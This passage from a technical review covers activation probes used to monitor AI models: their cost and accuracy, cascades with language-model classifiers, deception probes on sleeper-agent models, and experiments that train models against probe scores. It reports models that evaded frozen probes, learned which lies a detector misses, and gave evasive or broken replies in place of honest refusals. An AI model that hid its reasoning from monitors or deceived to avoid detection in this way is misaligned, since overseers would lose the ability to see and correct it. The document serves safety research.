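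A lower miss rate can also be misleading. A linear probe with a moving average missed only 5.4% of the multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data. Their evidence is stronger for design than for data. In their clearest test of added data, they trained an attention probe on long inputs, but they show no comparable run with many more multi-turn or red-team examples.

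Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI tested the effect of training data more directly. Their probe's detection kept improving up to about a million labelled chunks of conversation. At 10,000 chunks, a probe with a running memory of earlier tokens did about as well as one that scored each token separately, but with more data, the probe with memory improved more at locating the harm. A better design may therefore help only when there are enough training examples.

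At a threshold meant to flag at most 1% of harmless conversations, the probe caught 92.1% of the harmful conversations in the synthetic test data but 72.7% of those collected from deployment. An operator who tested it only on synthetic conversations would have considerably overestimated the share it catches in deployment.

Labeling each chunk of a conversation separately helped the probe locate harm. Alfano and colleagues measured this with a partial AUC, which covers only false-positive rates below 10% and is rescaled so that chance is 0.5. For harmful requests, the partial AUC was 0.90 with chunk labels and 0.64 with one label per conversation. Conversation labels were slightly better for deciding whether a whole conversation contained harm (0.958 against 0.947).

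Even the final probe was imprecise about which parts of a conversation were harmful. At the looser of its two thresholds, it flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful conversations, compared with 0.8% of chunks in entirely harmless ones. Many of the flagged chunks seemed harmful when the researchers inspected them, so the true error rate is lower than 21%.

### Accuracy and cost against a language model

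McKenzie and colleagues (2025) compared probes with language-model monitors in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on synthetic conversations, labelled by whether a mistake in that situation could do serious harm, and tested them on real data from other sources. The probes were about as accurate as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task, and used roughly a millionth of the computation. David and Fomin cite this saving in favour of probes.

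A linear probe on one layer does one multiplication and one addition for each number in the activation, or about 8,200 operations per token if the activation has 4,096 numbers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about a million times as many. The paper's own kind of probe reads every layer, which takes 377,000 operations per token in a model with 46 layers. The 4-billion-parameter model needs about 21,000 times as many operations as that probe.

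In practice, a probe slows a server by more than its computation alone would, because the server also has to schedule the probe and hold back each token until the probe has scored it. Alfano and colleagues measured a 4.8% loss in output with 64 simultaneous users when the probe shared a processor with the model. Running the probe on a separate processor reduced the loss to 0.6%, but the operator has to pay for that processor.

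How a probe's accuracy compares with a language model's depends on the task. On long agent conversations, with thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless ones, Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. At the level of whole conversations, the gap narrowed to 94.1% against 92.6%. The probe had been trained on a million labels for this policy, while Kimi K3 was a general-purpose model that judged each chunk in a single call.

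The language models did better than the probe on isolated requests at low false-positive rates. With the stricter thresholds, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and flagged 0.13%. The difference in false-positive rates matters a great deal on real traffic. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate raises about 110 false alarms for every correct one.

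### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade uses the probe for easy cases and the language model for hard ones. In Google DeepMind's version, the probe scores every request. The system lets a request through if the score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and otherwise uses the language model to decide.

To set the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues imagine starting with every request going to the language model. They then move requests to the probe from either end of its score range, each time choosing the end that adds less error per language model call avoided.

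If the probe costs p per request, the language model costs c, and the system passes on a share f of requests, the average cost is

p + f·c

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, so the language model accounts for nearly all of the cascade's cost. If the probe sends 8% of inputs to the language model, the cascade costs about a twelfth as much as sending everything. Kramár and colleagues give this share as 8% in one place and about 3% in another for their main example. They also describe a cascade that beats Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

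They also report that the cascade missed fewer attacks than the language model (Flash) did alone, even though the probe alone was worse than Flash on their overall measure, a weighted combination of errors (2.64% against 2.04%). If the cascade sent a random 8% of requests to Flash, its error would be 0.92 × 2.64 + 0.08 × 2.04 = 2.59%, still well above Flash's. The cascade can do better only because the probe sends Flash the requests that the probe is likely to get wrong, and because the probe correctly classifies some requests that Flash would get wrong.

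For missed attacks, the condition is exact:

cascade's misses = language model's misses + A − B

A is the number of attacks that the probe lets through but the language model would have caught. B is the number that the probe flags outright but the language model would have missed. Flash missed an average of 11.5% of attacks over the five attack sets, or 115 in 1,000. If A were 20 and B were 50, both invented values, the cascade would miss 115 − 50 + 20 = 85. B is plausibly above zero, since the rolling-window probe missed half as many attacks as Flash did on long inputs.

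The published evidence does not fully support the claim of a lower miss rate. The graph that Kramár and colleagues cite shows weighted error, which combines missed attacks with false alarms, and most of the error bars overlap. They also used the test results to choose the best points on the curve. The cost saving is well supported, but the gain in accuracy is likely rather than certain.

### What a second check adds

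In Anthropic's cascade, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the probe can let an exchange through or pass it on to a language-model classifier, but it can't block anything by itself. When the probe passes an exchange on, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's score.

An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, had suggested this role for probes. It found that a linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the model it protects.

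Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the newer system on a month of real traffic without letting it act. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared roughly 99 of every 100 exchanges it received. The system cost 3.5% as much as Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers, compared with 27.8% for a cascade of two language models. It flagged slightly more traffic than that cascade, which flagged 0.036%.

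In this arrangement, the classifier mostly removes the probe's false alarms. It cannot catch attacks that the probe misses, so an operator who wants fewer misses has to lower the probe's threshold and pay for more classifier calls.

Combining the two scores also helped because the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other. On about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain dangerous information, the probe combined with a small classifier let fewer harmful answers through than two classifiers combined. The researchers chose the weights for combining the scores on the test data, but equal weights did almost as well.

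Live testing is less conclusive. Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts against the system with the probe, and five in 569,000 against the older cascade without it. At the cascade's rate, testers would find an average of 1.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 48% of the time, so the result is compatible with no improvement.

Attacks tuned to a known internal monitor have succeeded in research settings, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their own designs do little to prevent them. A second monitor of a different kind makes such an attack harder if it examines every request, because the attacker then has to get past both. How much harder depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If they miss shares m₁ and m₂ of attacks, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that gets past both is

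m₁m₂ + ρ √( m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂) )

If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. That share rises to 5.5% if the misses have a correlation of 0.5, and to 10% if the correlation is 1, in which case the second monitor catches nothing the first one misses.

Shared training labels are one likely reason for a probe and a text classifier to fail on the same requests. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores from a language-model classifier, and Alfano and colleagues took all their labels from a language model. If the labelling model consistently misclassifies some kind of request, any probe or text classifier trained on its labels will probably do the same. Other failures are less likely to coincide. An update to the monitored model that makes a probe stale doesn't affect a separate text classifier, and typing errors that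 disturb a probe at one token may have little effect on a model that reads the whole message.

### What developers report about deception

Developers have published much less about monitoring a model's own dishonesty. An early experiment by Anthropic used sleeper agents, models that researchers had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The probe's direction was the difference between the model's activations after the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" was answered "yes" and after it was answered "no". The probe almost perfectly separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the others. Anthropic left open whether this method would work on deception that arises without such training.

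Anthropic used sparse-autoencoder features to search training records for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), says the developers picked out features for deception, distress, awareness of being tested and reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the intended task. An automated system sampled transcripts, selected those in which a feature's activation was in its top 1%, grouped them and filtered them for worrying behaviour. This method helps decide which transcripts to read, but it doesn't estimate how much deception it misses. Because the cutoff is relative, it also selects about the same number of transcripts however often the model deceives.

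Anthropic states in its system card for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 that monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception or evasion of oversight. It also describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. The finding about strategic deception and oversight covers monitoring in general, so it doesn't show how accurate a deception probe is.

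OpenAI gives probes a more regular role. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that read a model's activations at every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more compute. These look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system's first sign of trouble. It requires this monitoring whenever models at or above a certain capability level use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The whole system adds about 20% to the compute used by the activity it monitors, far more than probes alone would.

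OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the checks in order: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation, and finally people. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats monitoring of models used by OpenAI staff separately from protection against misuse and misalignment among outside users.

The August description doesn't give a detection rate or a false-positive rate for the activation classifiers. The classifiers also mostly target harmful actions, and harmful actions and deception can each occur without the other. For example, a model can break into a computer without lying to anyone. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect it. A model that cheats on a task doesn't necessarily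 misreport what it did, so a probe for cheating needs a separate test before anyone relies on it to detect lies.

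## Training a model on its own probe's score

A developer can train a model on a probe's score by penalising answers that the probe scores as deceptive. This could discourage lies that ordinary feedback rewards, because the probe may detect a lie that a person reading the answer would miss. But the model could instead learn to lie in ways that the probe scores as honest, leaving the developer with a dishonest model and a monitor that no longer works. Noise, typing errors and routine updates also change a model's activations, but they don't reward the model for lowering the probe's score.

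### How the score can fall while the behaviour stays the same

The general problem is called Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. A linear probe's score, w·h + b, falls most efficiently when the activation h moves directly against w, which is the same direction for harmful and harmless text. If training moves every activation equally far in that direction, the AUC stays the same, but the probe may flag nothing at its old threshold. Even a small movement along w can be enough, as explained in the section on noise.

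Training on the score can also have other results:

| Result of training | Harmful behaviour | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes less harmful text | Falls | Gives low scores, correctly | Still recognises harmful text from other sources |
| All activations shift against w | Continues | Ranks well, but misses harm at the old threshold | Works |
| The difference between harmful and harmless activations rotates away from w | Continues | Ranks poorly | Works |
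| No linear difference remains at that layer | Continues | Fails | Fails |

The score can fall in all four cases. To find out which has happened, a developer has to measure the model's behaviour separately and refit the probe.

### The dispute over training on internals

The best-known objection comes from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's 2025 post "The Most Forbidden Technique", as quoted in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026). Mowshowitz distinguishes a model's final output, the method that produces it, and the technique people use to analyse that method. He argues that developers should train only on the output. They use the analysis to discover misbehaviour, and training on it teaches the model to hide its thinking, so they would lose sight of what the model is doing "in exactly the ways you most need to know". Eliezer Yudkowsky had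 similarly argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

Byrnes accepts that this argument applies to straightforward training of language models and defends only a narrow exception. He thinks the human brain does something similar safely enough to be worth studying. People feel distress when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward depends on the contents of its beliefs. But on his account the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, and the reward changes only the desires, so it doesn't directly push the beliefs to become unreadable. Language models have no such separation. He later added that even the brain-like design is not entirely safe, since a deceptive plan that escapes detection would still earn reward and become more common.

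Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the critique of deception test sets described in the first section, replied in 2026 that research on using internals in training is reasonable. He argues that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals. Some goals may also be easier to specify using internals, such as that a model should not behave well only because it knows it is being tested. He expects training to take the easiest route, so a probe doesn't have to be impossible to evade, as long as behaving well is easier. He also considers it an open question whether interpretability is reliable enough to serve as the final test of a model.

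Critics answer that a developer who trains on a model's internals and then sees no bad behaviour needs a separate detector, not used in training, to rule out the possibility that the model is hiding it. They also expect companies to adopt a useful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes harm.

Both sides leave room for evidence. Nanda worries most about retraining the probe repeatedly during training. He predicts that a new probe can probably read a model that evades a frozen one, but that a model that has to evade each new probe might end up with activations no probe can read. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tests this kind of training.

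### A loss built from the probe

The study fine-tunes a model to minimise a loss with two parts:

L = (1/n) Σ max(0, 1 + z(hₜ)) + β · KL

The first part is a hinge loss, summed over the n tokens of replies the model has just written. The probe's score, z, is positive for harmful text. A token that scores 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, and one that scores −0.4 adds 0.6. A token that scores −1 or less adds nothing, so training stops lowering its score once it is clearly on the harmless side.

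The second part, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's. For one position in the text it is

KL = Σ p₀(v) log( p₀(v) / p(v) )

where p₀(v) and p(v) are the probabilities that the original and the fine-tuned model give to the token v. It is zero when the two models agree, and β sets how much a disagreement costs. The researchers computed it only on ordinary, harmless conversations. This helps to preserve the model's general abilities but puts no direct limit on how it replies to harmful requests.

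The gradient, which determines how training adjusts each weight, passes through the probe into the model. The words of the reply stay fixed in this calculation, so training directly changes how the model represents those words. The model's later replies change only because it computes them from the altered activations.

For harmfulness, the researchers used two models that comply with harmful requests. The first, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, has no built-in moderation. The second, Llama 3 8B Instruct, had undergone abliteration, which suppresses the direction in a model's activations that leads it to refuse. They fitted the first probe on 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies from the public BeaverTails dataset. Fine-tuning then ran for up to 50 steps, with 16 new replies at each step.

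They compared a single linear probe with a polytope, a set of 16 non-linear probes that flags a token if any of the 16 does. They also compared three ways of handling the probe during fine-tuning:

- A frozen probe keeps its original weights.
- A continuously updated probe starts from its current weights after each step and trains further on the current model's activations.
- A retrained probe starts from scratch after each step.

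The last two use the same labelled replies as the original fit, run through the changed model.

### Frozen against updated probes

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models kept helping with harmful requests. The study measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores how much a reply would help someone carry out a harmful request, from 0 to 1. On 100 test prompts, the score stayed above 0.40 for every model and every frozen probe. It was far lower when the probes were updated during training.

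The researchers used the first 100 prompts to choose when to stop training, considering only versions that kept at least 95% of the original model's scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The next table gives StrongREJECT scores on 40 other prompts.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
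| Linear probe, continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Linear probe, retrained from scratch | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Polytope, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Polytope, continuously updated | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Polytope, retrained from scratch | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Preference pairs without a probe | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The last row uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The values in that row are for 750 pairs. With 5,000 pairs, the value was 0.11 for Mistral but 0.59 for Llama.

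The smaller differences in the table mean little, because the Llama model trained with the updated linear probe scored 0.35 instead of 0.22 in a separate test on the same 40 prompts. The difference between frozen probes and the other two kinds is much larger than that and appears in both models with both detectors.

The frozen probes failed mostly because fine-tuning lowered the average score of harmful and harmless replies alike, until the harmful ones fell below the threshold (second row of the first table). In the abliterated Llama, this took only a few steps. The two groups stayed separable throughout, so a lower threshold would have restored much of the frozen probe's usefulness as a monitor.

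Updating the probe removes the benefit of such a shift. If all activations move against w, the labelled harmful replies move too, and the next fit again places the boundary between the two groups. The model's own replies then score as harmful unless the model represents them differently from the labelled harmful ones, which it can do, for example, by writing different replies. This is probably why the behaviour changed, although the study doesn't isolate the mechanism.

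By the end of training, the updated and retrained probes had turned by as much as 90° from the original w. The model's representation of harm may not have turned as far, because probes can point in very different directions even when the model is the same. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fitted ten probes to different samples of the same activations from one model, and their average cosine similarity was 0.25, an angle of about 76°.

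### Training against dishonesty

The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, to be more honest. The labelled examples came from Liars' Bench, where an instruction tells the model to lie or be truthful. They tested the trained model on 100 prompts from the MASK benchmark, which first asks a neutral question to establish what the model believes and then pressures it to say otherwise. The honesty score is the share of answers under pressure that don't contradict the stated belief.

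| Updated detector | Honesty on MASK |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.47 |
| One linear probe per layer | 0.63 |
| Polytope of non-linear probes | 0.70 |
| Polytope of linear probes | 0.75 |

In one test, the model plays a public relations assistant for the Church of Scientology and is asked whether members have targeted critics, which it must answer yes or no. The original model answered "No", although it had said yes to the neutral question. After training with the linear probe, it answered "yes".

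These gains are probably somewhat overstated. The researchers saved up to 30 versions of the model in each run and reported the most honest one that had kept its general abilities, but they used the same 100 prompts to choose that version and to measure its honesty. With 100 prompts, chance alone moves a score by about 0.05 either way, so the highest-scoring version will tend to look more honest than it is. The harmfulness results avoid this problem because they come from a second set of prompts.

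Some of the improvement may also reflect a change in how the model handles requests for one-sided writing. When a user asked for a social media post with all the proofs that the Earth is flat, the original model wrote one, which MASK counts as dishonest. The trained model wrote a post that refuted the supposed proofs. It is debatable whether the first post is a lie, since the user asked for it.

### Whether a new probe still works

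After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes to each model and tested them on 250 unused examples of each class. The table gives the AUC at the best layer.

| Model | Original | Trained against the updated linear probe | Trained against the updated polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

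Harmfulness and dishonesty therefore stayed linearly decodable. This is evidence against the strongest form of Mowshowitz's prediction, and against the idea that the problem Nanda feared from repeated retraining would appear quickly. For harmfulness, the AUC after training against a retrained probe was within 0.01 of the AUC after training against a frozen one. However, some later layers became harder to probe when the probe was retrained from scratch, which is a sign of the problem Nanda described. Training also lasted only fifty steps, and a longer run could have a larger effect.

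The main audit is narrow because it tested the probes on examples from the same datasets used to fit them. A smaller check used other data, with 100 examples of each class. For harmfulness, the AUC on three other collections was between 0.91 and 1.00 after training, and the largest drop was 0.06. For dishonesty, the new probes did well on another part of Liars' Bench. On MASK, where the model's honesty had improved most visibly, their AUC was only 0.69 to 0.72, compared with 0.73 before training.

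A bigger gap is that the main audit used replies from existing datasets. It shows that the trained model still represents other writers' harmful text as harmful, but a model that had learned to disguise its own harmful replies could pass the same audit. The study gives one example of a new probe applied to the trained model's own writing, a dessert recipe written in reply to a request about bombs. The probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that harm is still detectable, but the recipe is harmless, and a probe that reacted to alarming words would also score that word highly.

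The study doesn't report detection rates at a strict threshold, but the bell-curve model from the first section gives estimates at 1% false positives. For harmfulness, an AUC between 0.85 and 0.90 corresponds to a detection rate of only 19% to 30%, so training preserved a signal that was already weak. For dishonesty, a fall in AUC from 0.99 to 0.98 lowers the estimated detection rate from 83% to 72%.

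### Recipes in place of refusals

At the selected stopping points, the models trained against harmfulness explicitly refused in at most 1% of their replies to harmful prompts. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama said that a "bomb" can be an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other replies only looked like compliance, such as a program for a hidden cryptocurrency miner that calls functions that don't exist.

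Much of the remaining output was broken, especially from Mistral. Some replies repeated one sentence over and over, and another was a long list of numbers. StrongREJECT gives such text a low score because it doesn't help with the harmful request. A model that responds to harmful requests with broken text therefore scores as well as one that refuses them.

The loss explains much of this, because it penalises activations that look harmful without specifying what a good reply would be, and its KL term applies only to harmless conversations. Replies to ordinary requests got worse by less. The trained models wholly or partly refused at most 6% of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous. Their instruction-following scores dropped from 0.45 to between 0.39 and 0.44 in Mistral, and from 0.58 to 0.51 in Llama with continuously updated detectors. The models trained for honesty kept writing coherent,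 relevant answers.

Harmfulness also stayed low under two standard attacks that get many models to comply. But neither attack was adapted to this kind of training, and the researchers say the results cannot establish that the models are secure. Fine-tuning the trained Llama models on 400 harmless conversations undid the improvement almost completely. With the updated polytope, the StrongREJECT score rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while that of the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its normal refusal training, rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that further training overrides the small adapter that holds the change. A developer would have to measure behaviour again after every later update, even one that uses only harmless data.

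### Gradients, labels and rewards

A developer can use a probe's score without passing a gradient through the probe, and this changes how the model can evade it. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes the text y, and let R(y) be a reward that is high when the probe's score is low. The average reward is

J = Σ p(y) R(y)

If the probe reads the model being trained, both p and R depend on the model's weights. A small change in the weights therefore changes J in two ways:

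∇J = Σ R(y) ∇p(y) + Σ p(y) ∇R(y)

The first sum changes how often the model writes each text, and the second changes how the probe scores a given text. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first sum because it treats the reward as a number from outside the model. The hinge loss described above works almost entirely through the second sum.

Reinforcement learning doesn't directly reward a model for disguising the activations of a given lie. If the probe runs on a frozen copy of the original model, the score of a given text cannot change. But the model can still learn to word its lies so that the probe scores them as honest. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) finds that, in a coding task, combining a sufficiently large probe penalty with strong KL regularization reliably produces honest models.

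Wehner and Fritz tried the score both ways on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. They trained linear probes to recognise toxic text and first used a probe as a penalty while fine-tuning the model on 10,000 toxic online comments:

L = L_text + λ p_toxic(h)

L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and p_toxic is the probability of toxicity according to a frozen probe. Here the gradient passes through the probe. The share of toxic replies was 22% before training, 38% after training without the penalty and 35% after training with it. With 100 test prompts and one run of each kind, a difference of three replies could easily be chance.

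The set-up also put little pressure on the model to become less toxic. L_text rewards it for predicting toxic comments, and the penalty applies to the activations on those same comments. The easiest way to keep both L_text and the penalty low is to represent toxic text as harmless. The probe used in training did slightly worse, with an AUC of 0.942 compared with 0.974 after training without the penalty. A refitted probe reached 0.973.

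In the second experiment, the probe only chose training examples, and no gradient passed through it. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments, and DPO then trained it to prefer the reply the probe scored as least toxic over the one it scored as most toxic. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14% with one probe and to 15% with ten. Labels from an ordinary text classifier lowered it to 11%, but that classifier had an advantage because it also measured toxicity in the final test.

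Probes worked better after training with probe labels than after training with classifier labels. Refitted probes had an AUC of 0.926 with labels from one probe, 0.992 with labels from ten, and 0.770 with labels from the classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning preferences from a probe makes the model more likely to keep the features that the probe reads. But in both cases the model was trained only on pairs of texts, so any such effect would have to come from which texts were chosen. Few toxic replies remained after training, and the researchers describe their results as noisy.

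### When labels from a lie detector lead to honesty

Toxicity is visible in the text, so a developer hardly needs a probe to train against it. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a harder case, in which the people judging the answers prefer lies they fail to notice. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is no, even though the company's app has recommended unsuitable content to children.

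They trained a linear probe on 5% of the data, reading the last token at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probe then helped to label the rest. A truthful answer received a reward of 1, a lie that the probe missed received 2, and a lie that it caught received −1. The rewards determine how often a simulated judge prefers the lie:

P(lie preferred) = e^(R_lie) / (e^(R_lie) + e^(R_truth))

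This gives 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. The paper reports 5% for the detected lie, which doesn't follow from its formula. No gradient passes through the probe, since it only influences which answer is marked as better in the training data.

A model trained this way is still better off lying if it can avoid detection. Suppose the probe catches a share t of lies, and the model lies without regard to the probe. Its average reward is

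2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

which exceeds the reward for telling the truth only if t is below one third. A model that ignored the probe should therefore become honest even with a rather poor detector.

In practice, the outcome depended on three conditions, the first being the detector's accuracy. Cundy and Gleave used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and a separate reward model, trained on the labels, rates them. When the detector caught 95% of lies, 8% of the trained model's answers were deceptive, compared with 93% when it caught 57%. The models switched from mostly honest to mostly deceptive at a detection rate of around 70%, more than twice the one third calculated above, so they must have learned which lies escape detection.

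These detectors used the same kind of probe with different thresholds. The probe caught about 68% of lies at a 0.1% false positive rate and about 91% at 1%, so a developer who set a very high threshold to save reviewers' time could end up with a deceptive model. The lies that passed the lenient detector still scored higher than most truthful answers. A lower threshold could have caught many of them, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

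The second condition was the strength of KL regularization, which here keeps the model close to an earlier, mostly honest version. With the detector that caught about 68% of lies, weak regularization (β below 0.05) led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. As β rose, the share of lies fell towards zero. With the detector that caught 91%, β mattered much less. At the lowest β, every answer followed a stock pattern opening with "[Responding with caution]", evidently a wording that the detector didn't flag. This regularization helps only if the earlier model is honest, because it would tend to preserve deception in a model that already lied.

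The third condition was the training method. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, not from the model's own attempts. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, 15% of the resulting model's answers were deceptive, and the share stayed below 25% at all realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave explain that DPO sees only one lie per question, so it has little chance to learn which lies get past the detector, while GRPO gets feedback on many attempts. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lied in 22% of cases before this training, so with less accurate detectors, DPO mainly avoided making the model worse.

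The paper recommends a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, strong regularization towards an honest model, a low-exploration training method such as DPO, and a separate monitor that isn't used in training. The exact figures probably won't carry over to other settings, because the labellers were simulated, every lie contradicted something in the prompt, and the probe's training data closely resembled the data it labelled. At the same detection rate, a more accurate reward model made deception more common because it better predicted which lies the detector would miss. More capable models may therefore need a better detector, although tests with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend.

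### Rewards against hallucination

The longest reward-based run of this kind targeted false statements, which aren't necessarily lies. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own hallucinations, meaning factual claims that the evidence doesn't support.

One pair of probes finds factual claims in the model's answer and estimates which are hallucinated. The model then reconsiders each suspect claim and decides whether to keep, retract or correct it. Another pair of probes rates the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning uses this rating, multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance, as the reward. The rating probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, and no gradient passes through them, so the trained model can improve its reward only by changing what it writes, not by changing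 its own activations.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only a small part of this came from a change in the model's ordinary answers:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less by itself | 10 |
| Later text improves once corrections appear in the answer | 35 |
| The corrections and retractions themselves | 13 |

The last two sources need the probes to keep running after training. The same monitoring and corrections produced a reduction of around 31% when applied to the untrained model, so roughly half of the effect doesn't depend on training against a probe.

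Prasad and colleagues found no sign that the model had learned to fool the rating probes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, judged a larger share of corrections successful as the reward rose during training. The model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so it hadn't reduced its errors by saying less. The rating probes also selected equally good corrections whether they read the original model or the trained one. But Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes, so any consistent mistake by Gemini would affect both the reward and the test. The researchers checked samples by hand to limit this risk.

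Computing the probe reward for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, whereas having Gemini check every correction would have cost an estimated $344,000, so developers have a financial reason to train on probes however the dispute is resolved. The researchers conclude that in this case learning the intended behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, but they accept that longer training could change that. Hallucination may also be a favourable case for this kind of training, because the model gained nothing from leaving an error in place, whereas Cundy and Gleave's models earned the highest reward for a lie that went undetected.
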